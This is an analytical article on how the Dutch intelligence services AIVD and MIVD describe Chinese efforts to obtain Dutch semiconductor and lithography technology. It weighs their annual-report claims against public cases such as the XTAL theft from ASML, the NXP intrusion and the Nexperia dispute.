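# Dutch intelligence warnings about Chinese targeting of the Dutch chip and lithography sector

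## The Dutch chip industry and the two services that issue the warnings

The two Dutch intelligence services, the civilian General Intelligence and Security Service (AIVD) and the military Defence Intelligence and Security Service (MIVD), both warn in public that China is trying to obtain Dutch semiconductor technology. Their warnings appear mainly in the annual reports they publish each spring, and cover hacking, insiders, company takeovers, recruitment and the evasion of export rules. People disagree about how much the publicly known cases prove, and about how far the warnings shaped the Dutch export controls on chipmaking machines. Most of that disagreement concerns ASML, a company in Veldhoven, near Eindhoven, which makes the machines that print the finest circuits on computer chips.

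### Lithography and ASML

Chipmakers build chips layer by layer on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and use lithography to set the pattern of each layer. They first coat the wafer with a light-sensitive material. The lithography machine then shines light onto a mask, a plate that carries the pattern at several times its final size. Lenses or mirrors shrink the image and project it onto the coating, one small field at a time, until the pattern covers the wafer. A chemical developer washes away part of the coating, and other machines etch or add material in the gaps. An advanced chip goes through dozens of these rounds, and each layer has to line up with the one below to within a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre).

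How fine a pattern the machine can print depends above all on the wavelength of its light. Engineers estimate the width of the narrowest line with a simple formula:

$$\text{width} = k_1 \cdot \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $NA$ (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can handle, and $k_1$ is a coefficient that a good factory can reduce to about 0.3. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines mostly use light of 248 or 193 nanometres. The best of them, the immersion machines, keep a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. They can print lines about 43 nanometres wide in a single exposure at 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. The formula gives about 12 nanometres for ASML's standard EUV machines, which have an aperture of 0.33, and about 7 for its newest ones, which have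 an aperture of 0.55.

DUV is still good enough for most layers of most chips. A chipmaker without EUV can also make finer lines than a single DUV exposure allows by exposing the same layer several times with shifted patterns. This is slower and ruins more chips, but it works, which is why the dispute over export licences also covers DUV machines.

EUV machines are very hard to build because the light they use has such a short wavelength. Air and glass both absorb it, so the light has to travel through a vacuum and be directed by mirrors. Producing it requires a laser to hit tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second. In *Financial performance*, part of ASML's annual report for 2025, chief financial officer Roger Dassen writes that even a thousandth of a degree of temperature change may matter greatly in operations needing nanometre accuracy. Drawings of such a machine would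 therefore be only partly useful to a rival, because much of the value lies in knowing how to keep it running day after day in a customer's factory.

ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines and the dominant maker of DUV machines, according to a January article by Caixin Global (2026). Its DUV competitors are two Japanese companies, Nikon and Canon. Chinese firms are trying to enter the market, but ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, does not regard them as a threat. Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026), on the company's third-quarter results, quotes him in October as seeing no notable progress among them and not enough drive. His view is informed but hardly disinterested, since he was speaking as the head of a listed company on results day.

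Anyone who wants to make the most advanced chips thus has to buy from ASML or reproduce what it knows, which is slow. The company spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025, and Fouquet says in the *Strategic report* section of its annual report that the first machine of the newest EUV type to reach a customer in full specification took almost ten years of work. According to the same section, ASML has more than 44,000 employees, 5,100 suppliers and over 60 locations, some of them in China. Its know-how is spread among them and can leak from any of them, through theft or when someone changes jobs.

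Governments care about the chip industry because chips have both commercial and military uses. In its July results, ASML (2026) attributed its present boom to investment in artificial intelligence, which it said was driving demand for advanced logic chips (processors) and memory. Armed forces also need computing power for guidance, sensors, codebreaking and weapons design, and they can draw on the same factories. Officials call goods and technology with both civilian and military uses *dual-use goods*, and exporting them can require a licence. Advanced lithography machines are dual-use goods.

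In 2025 ASML sold 48 EUV and 279 DUV systems and took in €32.7 billion. By July 2026 it expected to take in €43 to €45 billion that year, with capacity for about 65 standard EUV and about 130 immersion DUV machines. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports third-quarter sales of €11.7 billion, a record, and profit of €5 billion.

The usual figures for China's share of ASML's sales do not all measure the same thing. Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing* puts China at 41% of system sales in 2024 and 33% in 2025. For 2026 the company expects about 20%, as Zhang (2026) reported in October in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, but that is a share of total sales, which include servicing and upgrades. A third of the €24.5 billion in system sales in 2025 is about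 €8.1 billion, while a fifth of the total expected for 2026 is between €8.6 and €9 billion. Because the 2025 amount leaves out servicing, these numbers do not show whether sales to China are rising or falling. It does seem clear that China's share has shrunk largely because customers elsewhere are buying so much more. Dassen said in July, as reported in TMTPost's *阿斯麦CFO：2026年中国大陆市场销售额占比预计维持在20%左右* (2026), that the expected share had stayed at 20% since the start of the year, but the amount had grown with the overall forecast.

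ASML's sales in China are of DUV machines and services, since it has never delivered an EUV machine there. The company has a financial interest both in preventing theft, which could help create a competitor, and in avoiding tighter export rules, which would close off one of its largest markets.

The Dutch chip sector also includes NXP, a former division of Philips in Eindhoven, which designs and makes chips for products such as cars and industrial equipment. Nexperia, in Nijmegen, makes simple components such as diodes and transistors in enormous numbers. It split off from NXP in 2017, and the Chinese group Wingtech bought it two years later. The technical universities in Delft, Eindhoven and Twente train many of the sector's engineers and do research in fields such as optics, materials and chip design.

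### The AIVD and the MIVD

The AIVD, which falls under the Ministry of the Interior, investigates terrorism, extremism and foreign espionage in the Netherlands. It also gathers political intelligence about other countries, vets people for sensitive posts and advises organisations on digital security. The MIVD, which falls under the Ministry of Defence, monitors foreign armed forces and military technology, supports Dutch missions abroad and helps protect the defence industry. Chip technology concerns both services because China's economic and military plans both depend on it.

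The Prime Minister and the ministers of the Interior and of Defence decide which countries the two services investigate, and they record their decision in the Integrated Order. According to the AIVD's annual report for 2022, four other ministries, including Economic Affairs and Education, are closely involved. The list of countries is secret, but both services say openly that they investigate China.

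Dutch law requires the two services to cooperate as much as possible, and they work together closely on China. They share teams for cyber operations and for counter-proliferation (keeping weapons technology away from certain states), have a joint team that investigates China, and stepped up their joint work on economic security in 2022. When the AIVD and the MIVD make the same point about Chinese espionage in the same spring, the second statement therefore adds less than one from a service that had worked independently.

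The services use *economic security* broadly. The AIVD's 2022 report names three dangers: that other countries gain too much influence over vital sectors, such as telecommunications or the port of Rotterdam, through takeovers and investments that may be covert; that the Netherlands comes to depend on a single supplier for something essential; and that high-end knowledge and technology leave the country. *Knowledge security* is narrower and means protecting sensitive research and know-how against unwanted transfer abroad. Even a lawful research partnership may involve such a transfer. An *insider* is a current or former employee or business partner who passes on a company's confidential information, whoever receives it. The term covers an engineer who takes files to start a business as well as one who works for a foreign intelligence service.

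The services gather intelligence so that others can act on it. They cannot arrest or prosecute anyone, but they can send an official report to the public prosecutor, warn a company, or brief a minister. They also contribute to a government desk where universities can ask about risky partnerships, and a ministry reviewing a foreign takeover can ask the AIVD to check its files on the buyer. Much of this work never reaches a courtroom, so a lack of convictions is weak evidence that nothing happened.

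An independent commission, the TIB, must approve certain powers, such as hacking and telephone taps, before the services use them. A second commission, the CTIVD, has direct access to the AIVD's systems and investigates whether the services follow the law. Both examine legality rather than whether an assessment of China is correct. The parliamentary Committee for the Intelligence and Security Services (CIVD) is best placed to press the services on that question. Its handful of members, mostly party leaders, see classified material and meet behind closed doors.

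According to the CIVD's *Annual report 2024* (2025), the committee held 35 meetings in 2024, visited the joint China team in November, and twice discussed a Chinese hack in the Netherlands. In April its members asked why the AIVD had not alerted the victims. In June they noted that a new letter from the interior minister differed from what they had heard in April, and asked again. The public has not learned the answer, and the report does not identify the victims.

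### What a public annual report is

Each service writes a public annual report for the House of Representatives and a secret version for the CIVD. In an April 2024 note asking the defence minister to approve its public report on 2023, the MIVD (2024) said the report was meant to give an overview of the threats it had observed and to account publicly for its work. Other parts of the ministry had already reviewed the note, and the MIVD planned a news item for publication day and time for the director to speak to the press. A public annual report is therefore a government document approved by a minister, and partly a piece of public information. The AIVD says it uses its public information partly to raise awareness of economic espionage.

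The text usually leaves out whatever could expose a source or embarrass a victim. For example, the AIVD's report on 2022 describes how the services stopped an Iranian scientist from acquiring knowledge useful for a nuclear weapons programme at "a Dutch technical university", without naming the university or the field of research. It also describes hackers working for a state who tried for days to get into an intergovernmental organisation, which had taken the vulnerable software offline just in time, but it names neither the organisation nor the state. The services occasionally publish technical evidence separately, as they did in February 2024 about Chinese malware on a Dutch military network.

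The services have good reasons for this reticence. A named company might stop reporting break-ins, and a spy who learns how a service found him will change his methods. But when the AIVD writes that China targets Dutch companies "on a regular basis", an outsider cannot tell from the text how many companies were targeted, how many attempts succeeded, what was lost, or how the service knows that the Chinese state was responsible.

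Readers therefore have to judge such a sentence by what they know of the services that wrote it. The services have access to intercepted communications and hacked servers that no journalist or academic can match, and they know that the CIVD will discuss the secret version with them, which should discourage invention. But they also have their own interests. The report on 2022 contains both warnings of Chinese cyberattacks and an argument for a bill to ease the rules on the services' hacking and interception, on the ground that it would make them much more effective against countries such as China. This does not make the warnings false, since a service that really faced such attacks would presumably want the same bill.

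CIVD members agreed in April 2024 that, beyond what their annual report discloses, they may not discuss their meetings or papers with third parties or reveal what the services have failed to tell them. Under these rules, a member who thought, based on the secret report, that the public one overstated the case against China could not explain why, so the committee's silence does not show that the public report is accurate.

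## What the services said about China, and Beijing's answer

In its annual report on 2021, the AIVD stressed China's interest in Dutch communication, space and maritime technology. Both services named semiconductors in their reports on 2022. In the foreword to the MIVD's *Openbaar Jaarverslag 2022* (2023), its public annual report, director Jan Swillens listed the chip industry, quantum technology, aerospace and the maritime industry as sectors that attracted Chinese spies. The AIVD counted semiconductors among the key technologies China was seeking abroad. New intelligence may explain the change of emphasis, but by then Washington and Beijing were also in open dispute over chips.

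### How the services rank China

The AIVD's best-known statement about China concerns economic security and does not rank China above Russia as an overall threat. In the foreword to the service's report on 2022, Erik Akerboom, then its director-general, called China "the greatest threat to our economic security". The report also ranked China first as a threat to knowledge security. For national security as a whole, however, the AIVD ranked Russia and China together at the top. In the report on 2023, Akerboom wrote that China was the biggest threat from any state "besides Russia".

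The services' reasoning for the ranking starts with China's plans. According to the AIVD, China wants to become technologically independent of other countries and, by 2049 at the latest, to have armed forces as good as any in the world. Both aims require advanced technology that China does not yet fully have, so it looks for that technology in the West, including in the Netherlands, which is strong in several of the relevant fields. The MIVD makes a similar argument. These aims explain why China would want Dutch chip technology, but they do not show that it has stolen any, and many governments want an independent chip industry. The ranking therefore depends on what the services have seen China do, and the AIVD's chapters on China and on economic security give no figures showing how far China ranks ahead of other countries.

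The AIVD's list of three dangers to economic security comes from the *Threat Assessment State-sponsored Actors*, which the two services published with the National Coordinator for Counterterrorism and Security in November 2022. The 2025 edition, *Dreigingsbeeld Statelijke Actoren 2025*, describes the espionage threat from countries such as China, Russia and Iran as undiminished.

### Lawful and unlawful methods

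In its report on 2022, the AIVD counts investments, company takeovers and academic cooperation among China's legitimate methods, and espionage (digital or otherwise), insiders, covert investments and illegal exports among its illegitimate ones. An investment can therefore be either, depending on whether the buyer is open about who is behind it. The service writes that China often tries to hide the role of its government or army in a partnership, and that the disadvantages may only become visible years later.

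The MIVD's list is shorter and deals specifically with chips. In its report on 2022 it writes that China, in order to build an independent semiconductor industry, targets Dutch chip technology and companies through a combination of five methods:

- espionage, including hacking;
- insiders at Dutch companies;
- takeovers of chip companies, some of them strategic;
- attempts to get round export restrictions;
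- reverse engineering of technology that needs no export licence.

Hacking a company and evading export rules are illegal, and an insider who passes on trade secrets usually breaks the law as well. Buying a company is normally lawful unless the government blocks the sale. Reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it functions, is also usually lawful within the limits of patents and contracts, and companies everywhere do it to their competitors' products. The MIVD is concerned about these methods in combination. A state that can see a company's files, hire its staff and buy its suppliers may be able to piece together knowledge that no single method would provide.

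Reuters quoted this list in April 2024, when the MIVD published its next report. That report, the *Openbaar jaarverslag 2023* (2024), repeats all five methods in nearly the same words, so the quotation was current. The service describes the threat to the chip industry as continuing, but it does not say how many new attempts it saw in 2023, and the repeated wording is weak evidence of new activity.

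The MIVD also writes that the risk of covert acquisition grows as investment screening and export controls make it harder to acquire technology openly. This is plausible, since a buyer who can no longer order a machine has more reason to steal its design. Dutch protective measures could therefore lead to more spying, but the MIVD gives no figures to show whether this has happened.

The list in the MIVD's *Openbaar jaarverslag 2024* (2025) has four items. It no longer includes reverse engineering, and it replaces insiders with the recruitment of experts at Dutch companies. The Dutch verb, *werven*, can mean hiring people away or recruiting them as informants. Engineers are free to accept a job elsewhere if they leave their employer's secrets behind, but recruiting them as informants could be a crime. The AIVD also raised recruitment in its report on 2024, which CISO Community (2025), a Dutch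 site for information security managers, summarises as describing a broad espionage strategy that included recruiting Western scientists and employees of high-tech firms.

Recruitment matters a great deal in a field that depends so much on experience. The change in the MIVD's wording may be only an editorial choice, and it is not enough to conclude that China had stopped trying to recruit insiders.

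### The whole-of-society approach

The services include so many lawful activities because they think China seeks technology through many parts of its society. The AIVD describes a *whole-of-society approach* in which China uses state-owned and other companies, universities, the army, government bodies and the intelligence services, as well as Chinese students and employees living in the Netherlands. In its report on 2023, the AIVD links this approach to China's new counter-espionage law, which it says requires all Chinese citizens, including those abroad, to contribute to national security. The Chinese authorities can therefore call on students, academics and businesses in the Netherlands.

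The MIVD describes the same law more cautiously, writing in its report on 2023 that the law makes all Chinese people responsible for contributing "in theory". The difference matters to the thousands of Chinese people who study and work in the Dutch technology sector. The law means Beijing could ask an engineer in Eindhoven for help, but it is not evidence that Beijing has asked or that the engineer would agree. The AIVD writes that people with a Chinese background may be "asked or forced" to gather information, which makes some of them potential victims.

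In its report on 2024, the MIVD says it now looks mainly at unwanted transfers of knowledge, including open and legal ones, because China's approach blurs the line between normal exchange and espionage. It therefore uses the word "threat" for some conduct that would elsewhere count as ordinary competition. The MIVD worries about how China might use the technology, for example in weapons or to restrict human rights, and that Dutch companies could lose their lead or the Netherlands could come to depend on China. It also says China depends on unique Dutch knowledge for a large part of its chip production capacity.

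### What the services say they found

Some passages in the reports go beyond general descriptions of method. The MIVD writes in its report on 2022 that it recognised and managed to prevent several Chinese attempts to obtain technology that year, some of it military. It also reports four findings in more detail:

- **Doctoral students.** The MIVD first established in 2020 that China was gathering militarily relevant knowledge through Chinese doctoral students at Dutch technical universities. In 2022 it found that China was following the growing Western concern about this closely, and was taking steps to hide students' ties to its military industry better.
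- **Investments.** Together with the AIVD, it found links between investments in the Netherlands and Chinese government bodies that help develop China's own high-tech industry.
- **Cover companies.** It identified a few companies that China was using to get round export restrictions on militarily relevant technology.
- **Hired experts.** It writes that China steals weapon designs, sends talented students and professionals abroad to learn, and hires foreign experts on militarily relevant subjects.

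These examples are more specific than the list of five methods, but the MIVD does not say that any of them involved chips. The work on investments covered "various technology sectors", and the remarks about hired experts concern the West in general. The examples show that China uses such methods, which makes it more likely that it also uses them against chip companies.

The MIVD also says that cover companies are only part of the difficulty with exports. Under China's policy of *military-civil fusion*, civilian companies and universities work closely with the army. In priority sectors, the MIVD writes, the civilian and military sides can in effect no longer be told apart. If the MIVD is right, a Dutch official deciding on an export licence may not be able to establish who will use a machine and for what, even when a civilian customer answers honestly.

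The services' most direct statement about chips comes from a joint study of the sector. According to the MIVD, it and the AIVD concluded in 2023 that Chinese intelligence services posed a broad espionage threat to the semiconductor industry in several countries, including the Netherlands. Companies had to account for hacking, spies who gather information through personal contact, and insiders. The services name Chinese intelligence as the source of this threat, which they do not do for all five methods. They do not say what Chinese intelligence had obtained from a Dutch chip company, and an insider may not be working for any government.

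### Hacking and the defence network

The public evidence is strongest on hacking. In 2022 the MIVD called China the largest cyber threat to the Netherlands in quantitative terms, because no other state used so many different hackers against so many targets. It also found that commercial Chinese companies had helped China's army with several espionage campaigns that year.

In 2023 both services saw the campaigns become larger and technically better. Chinese groups concentrated on *edge devices*, the equipment that connects an organisation's network to the internet, such as routers, firewalls and the systems that let staff log in from home. The attackers first scanned for vulnerable devices and broke in automatically, and only later decided which victims were of interest. They sometimes exploited a weakness on the day it became public, and increasingly used weaknesses that nobody else knew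 about. One campaign infected 20,000 victims within a few months. Most of the victims may never have interested the hackers, so such totals are a poor measure of how much China wants from any one sector.

One of the victims in 2023 was the Dutch defence organisation. Hackers entered a network that one of its units used for research and development with outside partners. They left behind malware, later known as COATHANGER, made for Fortinet's FortiGate security devices. In February 2024 the MIVD published a technical report on the malware so that other users could check their equipment. It was the MIVD's first technical report on the methods of Chinese hackers. The AIVD writes that this was also the first time the two services had directly and publicly attributed such an attack to the Chinese state.

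Outside experts can examine the malware, which makes this case much easier to check than most of what the services publish. The attribution is harder to check because the MIVD based it on its own intelligence. The service has also written that Chinese hackers increasingly work through other people's hacked equipment, which makes it harder to tell who is behind an attack. If the attribution is right, Chinese state hackers broke into a Dutch military research network, but the services have not published comparable evidence about a chip company.

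The attacks on edge devices continued in 2024, often within hours or days of a weakness becoming known. The MIVD estimated that Chinese state hackers could draw on hundreds of supporting organisations, including companies that disguise the origin of an attack by routing it through the equipment of unsuspecting people in other countries. Chinese hackers had spent at least a year undetected inside large American telecom companies, which the MIVD took as a sign that Western services and security companies had only a limited grip on the threat.

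### The reports side by side

The table compares what the two services wrote about each year. The 2024 AIVD row draws on the AIVD's own English summary and CISO Community's summary.

| Service and year covered | How it describes or ranks the threat | Are chips named? | Methods listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIVD, 2022 | Greatest threat to economic and knowledge security; with Russia, greatest to national security | Yes, as a key technology | Investments, takeovers, academic cooperation; espionage, insiders, covert investments, illegal exports |
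| MIVD, 2022 | Largest cyber threat in quantity | Yes, in a separate passage | Espionage, insiders, takeovers, evasion of export rules, reverse engineering |
| AIVD, 2023 | Biggest state threat besides Russia | Not in the China chapter | Cyberattacks, espionage, insider operations, covert investments, illegal exports |
| MIVD, 2023 | Continuing threat to the chip industry | Yes, with a joint study | The same five as in 2022 |
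| AIVD, 2024 | Greatest threat to economic and knowledge security | Not in the English summary | Recruitment of scientists and high-tech staff, hacking |
| MIVD, 2024 | The Netherlands is an attractive target for spying | Yes | Espionage, recruitment of experts, takeovers, evasion of export rules |

The claims about chips in particular come mostly from the MIVD, while the AIVD tends to write about high technology in general. CISO Community's summary of the AIVD's report on 2024 lists artificial intelligence, quantum computing, robotics, agricultural technology and pharmaceuticals as fields that China wanted to dominate. The two services investigate China together, so this difference does not mean they disagree, but quoting the AIVD's ranking as if it were about ASML overstates what the AIVD said.

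### What ministers, directors and newspapers added

In May 2025 Ruben Brekelmans, then defence minister, told Reuters at a security conference in Singapore that Chinese spying on the Netherlands was intensifying and that the chip industry was of particular interest. Brekelmans was responsible for the MIVD and relied on the services for his information, so the interview is better read as a public endorsement of their view than as separate evidence for it.

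The services published their reports on 2025 in April 2026. The MIVD's *Openbaar jaarverslag 2025* (2026) again has a chapter on China, and so does the AIVD's report (2026), published two days later. According to Erasmus Magazine's *AIVD continues to warn about knowledge theft* (2026), the AIVD wrote that the Chinese threat to Dutch knowledge had "both broadened and deepened", and that Dutch companies, research institutions and the government had knowledge and technology unavailable at the same level elsewhere.

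At the presentation, the AIVD's new director, Simone Smit, said that national security had not been under pressure from so many sides for so long in the service's 80 years. The Jerusalem Post reported this as a threat coming chiefly from Russia and China, but DutchNews.nl's *The Netherlands faces more threats, at home and abroad* (2026) shows that the warning also covered extremism at home. Smit was describing all the threats combined, so her statement is little help in judging whether Chinese spying in particular had grown.

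Newspapers sometimes also add a company's name. Hong Kong's South China Morning Post ran a Reuters article on the MIVD's report on 2023 under the headline *Chinese spies targeted Dutch industries, including chipmaker ASML, to strengthen military*. The MIVD wrote about the semiconductor, aerospace and maritime industries, but did not mention ASML in its passages on China. The headline therefore doesn't show that the service found Chinese spies had targeted ASML in 2023, though the company may well be a target.

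### Beijing's answer

The Chinese government denies the accusations. It says that it opposes all forms of hacking and that claims of state-sponsored theft are groundless. It attributes such claims to a "Cold War mentality" and says that economic and scientific cooperation between China and the Netherlands benefits both countries.

Beijing's point about cooperation is a serious answer to part of the services' case. Investments, takeovers and joint research are lawful, and Dutch companies and universities enter into them expecting to gain. The AIVD agrees that China is a key trading partner and that Chinese institutions can be valuable partners, and it calls international cooperation essential for Dutch research. The services reply that a partnership can benefit both sides and still carry a risk that the Dutch partner cannot see, especially if the Chinese army conceals its involvement. Beijing's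 general praise for cooperation does not answer this because it does not address the concealment.

The charge of a Cold War mentality is about the services' motives, and their own texts give it some support. The MIVD treats the loss of a Dutch technological lead as a security problem in itself, even when China obtains the knowledge legally. To Beijing, this can look like an attempt to hold back a competitor, with espionage as the justification. A Dutch official could answer that chips have military uses and that China is rapidly building up its armed forces. Both descriptions may be true, but neither shows whether China has stolen anything.

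Beijing has answered the hacking allegations only with a denial, which does not explain the malware on the defence network. Users of the same equipment can check their own systems for that malware. Beijing is in a better position on the cover companies, the state-linked investments and the students' hidden military ties, because the services have not named any company, investor or student involved, which leaves the Chinese government little specific to rebut.

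## Do the known cases show theft directed by the Chinese state?

The services rarely name a company, but courts, newspapers and the companies themselves have made several cases public. These cases involve insiders, hackers, a takeover and recruitment, which are most of the methods on the MIVD's lists, so an outsider can use them to test the services' claim.

The services treat such cases as parts of one effort backed by the Chinese state. In April 2019, ASML instead blamed a theft at its American subsidiary on a few employees who wanted to make money. The services and ASML differ on who decided to take the secrets, which may end up in China either way.

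According to ABI Research's *Dutch Defense Minister Accuses China of Using Cyber Espionage*, the Netherlands could hold China legally responsible only by proving that the spies acted on China's instructions or under its direction and control. That is a strict standard for judging what probably happened, since intelligence services try not to leave such proof, but it suggests what evidence to look for. A message in which an official asks for particular files would point to the state, as would payment before the theft or delivery to an army laboratory. A business plan and a paying customer would point to private gain. Subsidies, honours or a job after the theft would fit either explanation, because a government that rewards people for bringing home scarce technology does not have to tell them to steal it.

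### XTAL and Dongfang Jingyuan

The best-documented theft took place in 2015 at Brion, an ASML subsidiary in Silicon Valley. Brion makes software for optical proximity correction, in which engineers distort the pattern on a mask so that it prints correctly despite the blurring of light that passes through very fine patterns. The software brings in less than 1% of ASML's revenue, but an ASML executive testified that a chip made without this correction would not work.

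A 2022 news article on the website of CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, describes the trial. Zongchang Yu, an engineer who had left ASML in 2012, founded XTAL near San Jose in January 2014 and Dongfang Jingyuan in Beijing a month later. He then hired engineers from ASML. When one of them, Song Lan, resigned in August 2015, ASML examined his computer and concluded that he had been working for both companies at once and had taken ASML files with him. Another, Wanyu Li, had copied all 2 million lines of the software's source code. According to ASML's forensic experts, he put part of it on a server that about 30 engineers at XTAL and Dongfang could use.

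In January 2016 XTAL won a $27 million contract to supply such software to Samsung, a longtime ASML customer. ASML sued XTAL that year. It said it had spent ten years and $100 million developing what XTAL had replicated in two years. Lan erased as much as 61 gigabytes from a hard drive after learning a lawsuit was coming, and Li broke the circuit board of his own drive before handing it over. XTAL's lawyer admitted that Li had stolen the code but said the company never used it.

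The jury did not believe this. In November 2018 it found that XTAL had stolen trade secrets and induced ASML employees to break their contracts, and that it had acted maliciously. The following May, ASML (2019) announced the court's final judgment of $845 million, based mainly on the research costs XTAL had saved. XTAL was bankrupt, so ASML expected to collect none of the money, though it gained XTAL's intellectual property. Li later pleaded guilty to a felony and Lan to a misdemeanour. Yu had left for China before the police came to arrest him.

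The trial did not settle whether the Chinese state was involved, because the judge told ASML to keep to its claims against XTAL. ASML's lead lawyer, Patrick Ryan, told the court that this was "a plot to get technology for the Chinese government". He alleged that Yu had set up both companies at the direction of Jingyuan Han, a steel magnate with several Communist Party positions, whose company owned more than half of Dongfang until 2019.

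In April 2019 the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad reported that Chinese spies were behind the theft. According to DutchNews.nl's *Chinese spies steal secrets from Dutch chip maker ASML* (2019), the newspaper had found that the thieves were senior research staff with indirect ties to China's science ministry. ASML (2019) rejected the report the same day. Peter Wennink, then its chief executive, said the suggestion of "a national conspiracy" was wrong and that a handful of employees had robbed the company to enrich themselves. Six days later the board of ASML (2019) wrote that the trial record and outside investigators had produced no evidence of "direct Chinese government involvement". It added that XTAL had South Korean as well as Chinese funding and wanted to sell its product to a South Korean customer that had also invested in it.

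ASML thus argued in court that there was a Chinese plot, then argued publicly a few months later that there wasn't. It had an interest in both positions, because a plot made XTAL look worse to a jury, while the press release shows that the company was worried about its business in China. In February 2022 it changed its emphasis again, warning in its annual report that Dongfang, which it described as related to XTAL, might be stealing its secrets.

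Dongfang's ties to the Chinese state are harder to reconcile with a purely private crime. Chinese authorities granted it a patent covering proximity correction software in 2019, and the industry ministry later named it a "little giant", a title that often brings investment. Yu watched the military parade for China's 70th anniversary from the reviewing stand, which is by invitation only. All of this came after the theft and could be a reward for a successful businessman. The Institute of Microelectronics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body, signed a research agreement with Dongfang in 2015, the year of the theft, and they later created a joint venture. The agreement linked the institute to the people who had the code, but there is no public evidence that it asked for the code or received it. China's foreign ministry called the allegations "malicious hype".

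The desire for profit and Beijing's support for Yu's Chinese company are therefore well established, but an instruction to steal is not. ASML's public account, which blames a few greedy employees in Silicon Valley, seems accurate but incomplete because it leaves out Yu's company in Beijing.

### The employee who reportedly went to Huawei

In February 2023 ASML disclosed that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology. The company said it did not consider the loss material to its business, but the employee might have broken export rules. The data concerned lithography tools and came from an internal product lifecycle management system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dutch chip sector at very high risk of Chinese interference*. Such systems store a product's technical documents, from design to servicing.

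ASML did not say where the person had gone. In October 2023 the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that he had moved to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company that has become central to China's chip industry. The Dutch IT news site Computable notes that NRC relied on sources around ASML, that there is no hard evidence he gave Huawei the data, and that Huawei denies any involvement. *Beyond Borders* (Girardi and Horan, 2026), a study for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, attributes the disclosure of the move to ASML itself. This makes the claim sound firmer than it is, since a company's own statement would carry more weight than unnamed sources.

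Even if NRC is right about the job, the job alone does not show that the state directed the theft. An engineer might steal files to impress a new employer, or because the employer or an official asked for them. Messages from before he left ASML could show which, but nobody has published any, and no court has examined the case.

Other insider cases have involved a commercial rival or a different country. IO+'s *Industrial espionage* (2026) describes a former Philips engineer who copied blueprints for CT scanners in 2017 and passed them to Guoli, a Chinese competitor that still uses them to make X-ray tubes. In July 2025 a court in Rotterdam sentenced a Russian engineer who had worked at ASML and NXP to three years in prison for passing chip information to a contact in Russia, in breach of sanctions. The theft of ASML files is therefore not enough to show Chinese involvement.

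### The intrusion at NXP

NRC reported in November 2023 that hackers had spent more than two years inside the network of the chipmaker NXP. The group, which security researchers call Chimera, got in around the end of 2017 and stayed until early 2020. It stole chip designs, according to Girardi and Horan. NXP noticed the intrusion only after the same hackers had broken into the booking system of the Dutch airline Transavia, where investigators found traffic to NXP's network. NXP said it had suffered no material damage.

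Security researchers link Chimera to China and had already seen it attack chipmakers in Taiwan. The Dutch services have not publicly attributed the NXP hack to anyone. ABI Research dates the hack to 2023, when it became public, and writes as if the services had blamed China for it in February 2024. The services' statement that month was about the malware on the defence network.

This case nevertheless fits the services' view better than any of the insider thefts. A rival chipmaker might pay for NXP's designs, but it would have little use for an airline's bookings, which can show an intelligence service who is travelling where. The hackers were also patient, which costs money, and they targeted a sector that Beijing has made a priority. But a contractor selling to several customers could have done the same, and the public evidence does not identify a Chinese agency that gave the orders or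 received the designs.

### Nexperia and its Chinese owner

Nexperia is a different kind of case because its Chinese parent, Wingtech, bought it openly. In September 2025 the Dutch economic affairs minister invoked the 1952 Goods Availability Act, and he announced this in October. The order let him block or reverse decisions at the company. He said serious shortcomings in how it was run threatened to deprive Europe of important knowledge and production capacity. According to Girardi and Horan, the government believed Wingtech was siphoning off intellectual property and moving production to China.

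The government based its intervention on bad management and the supply of chips, and did not accuse Wingtech of spying for Beijing. It therefore did not have to prove that the Chinese state had directed any wrongdoing. Separately, the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which handles disputes over how companies are run, suspended Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, as Nexperia's chief executive. Beijing responded to the intervention by blocking exports from Nexperia's factory in Guangdong. The minister suspended his order in November 2025, but the court's measures stayed in force.

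By late 2026 Wingtech and Nexperia were in litigation in both China and the Netherlands. Zhang (2026) reports in *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* that Wingtech is claiming 8 billion yuan from Nexperia and others for carrying out what Wingtech calls discriminatory Dutch measures. A court in Dongguan has frozen about 2.14 billion yuan in assets, along with Nexperia's stakes in four companies in China, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026).

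Nexperia has made its own $2 billion claim in Amsterdam, alleging that Wingtech, Zhang and two of Nexperia's Chinese units broke internal agreements and built a competing supply chain. Wingtech rejects the allegations and says the managers appointed by the Dutch court discriminate against Chinese investors, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber imposed further restrictions on Wingtech, including an order to withdraw some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and maintains that the ruling has no force in China, as Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reports.

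Nexperia's claim is about broken agreements and unfair competition, and a court could uphold it without finding that the Chinese state played any part. Girardi and Horan write that the Chinese government owns part of Wingtech, which gives Beijing a possible channel of influence. The export block shows that Beijing was willing to defend its company after the Dutch intervened, but it is much weaker evidence that Beijing had planned to move Nexperia's technology to China.

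A Belgian investigation may reveal more about takeovers. *Belgium's last chip fab was bought, mirrored, then closed* (Stan, 2026) reports that prosecutors have held a researcher from the chipmaker BelGaN since May over secrets he allegedly sent to a Chinese "mirror company". They are looking for a second suspect. The accusation is still unproven, but if prosecutors prove it, the case would be an example of insider theft alongside a takeover, the kind of combination the MIVD worries about.

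### Former ASML engineers and the Chinese EUV machine

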